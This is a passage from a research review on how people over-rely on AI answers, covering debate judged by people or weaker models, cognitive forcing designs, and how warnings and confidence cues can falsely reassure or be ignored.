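*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who each read one debate, while a single AI adviser produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started lower, and the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Most of the weaker language models that judged the debates in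 place of people showed no comparable gain, so a developer can't count on a weaker model to read the debate and pass on a reliable verdict.

### Making people think first

Friction is anything that slows a person down before they accept an answer, such as a delay or a request to decide alone first. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. Because these designs already require some effort, people save less effort by accepting an answer without thinking. People who decide first and know something about the subject can also check the answer against their own.

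According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance but has often made systems less usable and less satisfying. Whether it also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones depends on how they treat the right ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured how often people accepted faulty output and how often they doubted sound output in AI-assisted writing. It found no significant difference between the forcing designs in how often people doubted sound output, but all the designs could still have increased such doubt.

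*To Rely or Not to Rely?* added friction by giving people the AI's argument without its answer, and the bean-counting task shows how this can backfire. People saw the steps of the AI's estimate but had to do the final calculation themselves. If reliance means moving more than halfway toward the AI's number, people given the full estimate relied on good advice 80% of the time and on bad advice 61% of the time. Without the final number, both figures were 45%, so people no longer relied more on good advice than on bad. Some may have found the calculation more trouble than it was worth and ignored the advice altogether.

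Everyone in that experiment also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers did this because they thought showing the advice immediately could make overreliance artificially high. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests slowing the interaction or adding explanations only when a person's trust is unusually high or low, and reports that this reduces inappropriate reliance. This approach would annoy people less than delaying every answer, but it works only if the system estimates their trust correctly.

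### Ignored warnings and false reassurance

One objection to all these cues is that readers may take the absence of a warning as proof that an answer is right. *SpanUQ* warns that when some text is highlighted, a reader may assume that someone has checked the rest. An interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* read a high confidence score the same way: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, one person wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". False reassurance might also explain why red words increased agreement in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, because most of the text was unmarked.

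The direct evidence is weaker than these comments suggest. Nahar and colleagues tested whether an AI's refusals make its other answers seem more accurate, since people might think it answers only when sure. They found no such effect. In the 2024 experiment, people who sometimes saw first-person hedges accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw hedges. However, false reassurance seems most likely when part of a text is highlighted and the rest is plain, and neither a refusal nor a hedge at the start of an answer creates that contrast.

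Readers are also justified in feeling somewhat reassured when an answer isn't flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a program flags 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Only 40 of the 850 unflagged answers are wrong, or 4.7%. Before the flags, a reader spent two minutes checking each answer and caught half the errors. Now the reader checks only the flagged answers and still catches half the errors among them. Overreliance rises, because the reader accepts 70 wrong answers instead of 50. But checking takes 300 minutes instead of 2,000. If each of the 20 extra mistakes loses the reader 20 minutes, the reader saves 1,700 minutes and loses 400.

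The other objection is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* calls this alarm fatigue and suggests that its reminder may work best for new or occasional users. None of these experiments can test that properly, because participants saw at most a few dozen answers in one sitting.

A warning that appears on every answer has no validity, so learning to ignore it is reasonable. Even a valid warning becomes less useful as chatbots improve. In the example above, 60% of the flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the program flagged right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would flag six wrong answers and 99 right ones. About 94% of the flags would be false alarms, and a two-minute check of a flagged answer would be worth making only if a mistake wasted more than about 70 minutes.
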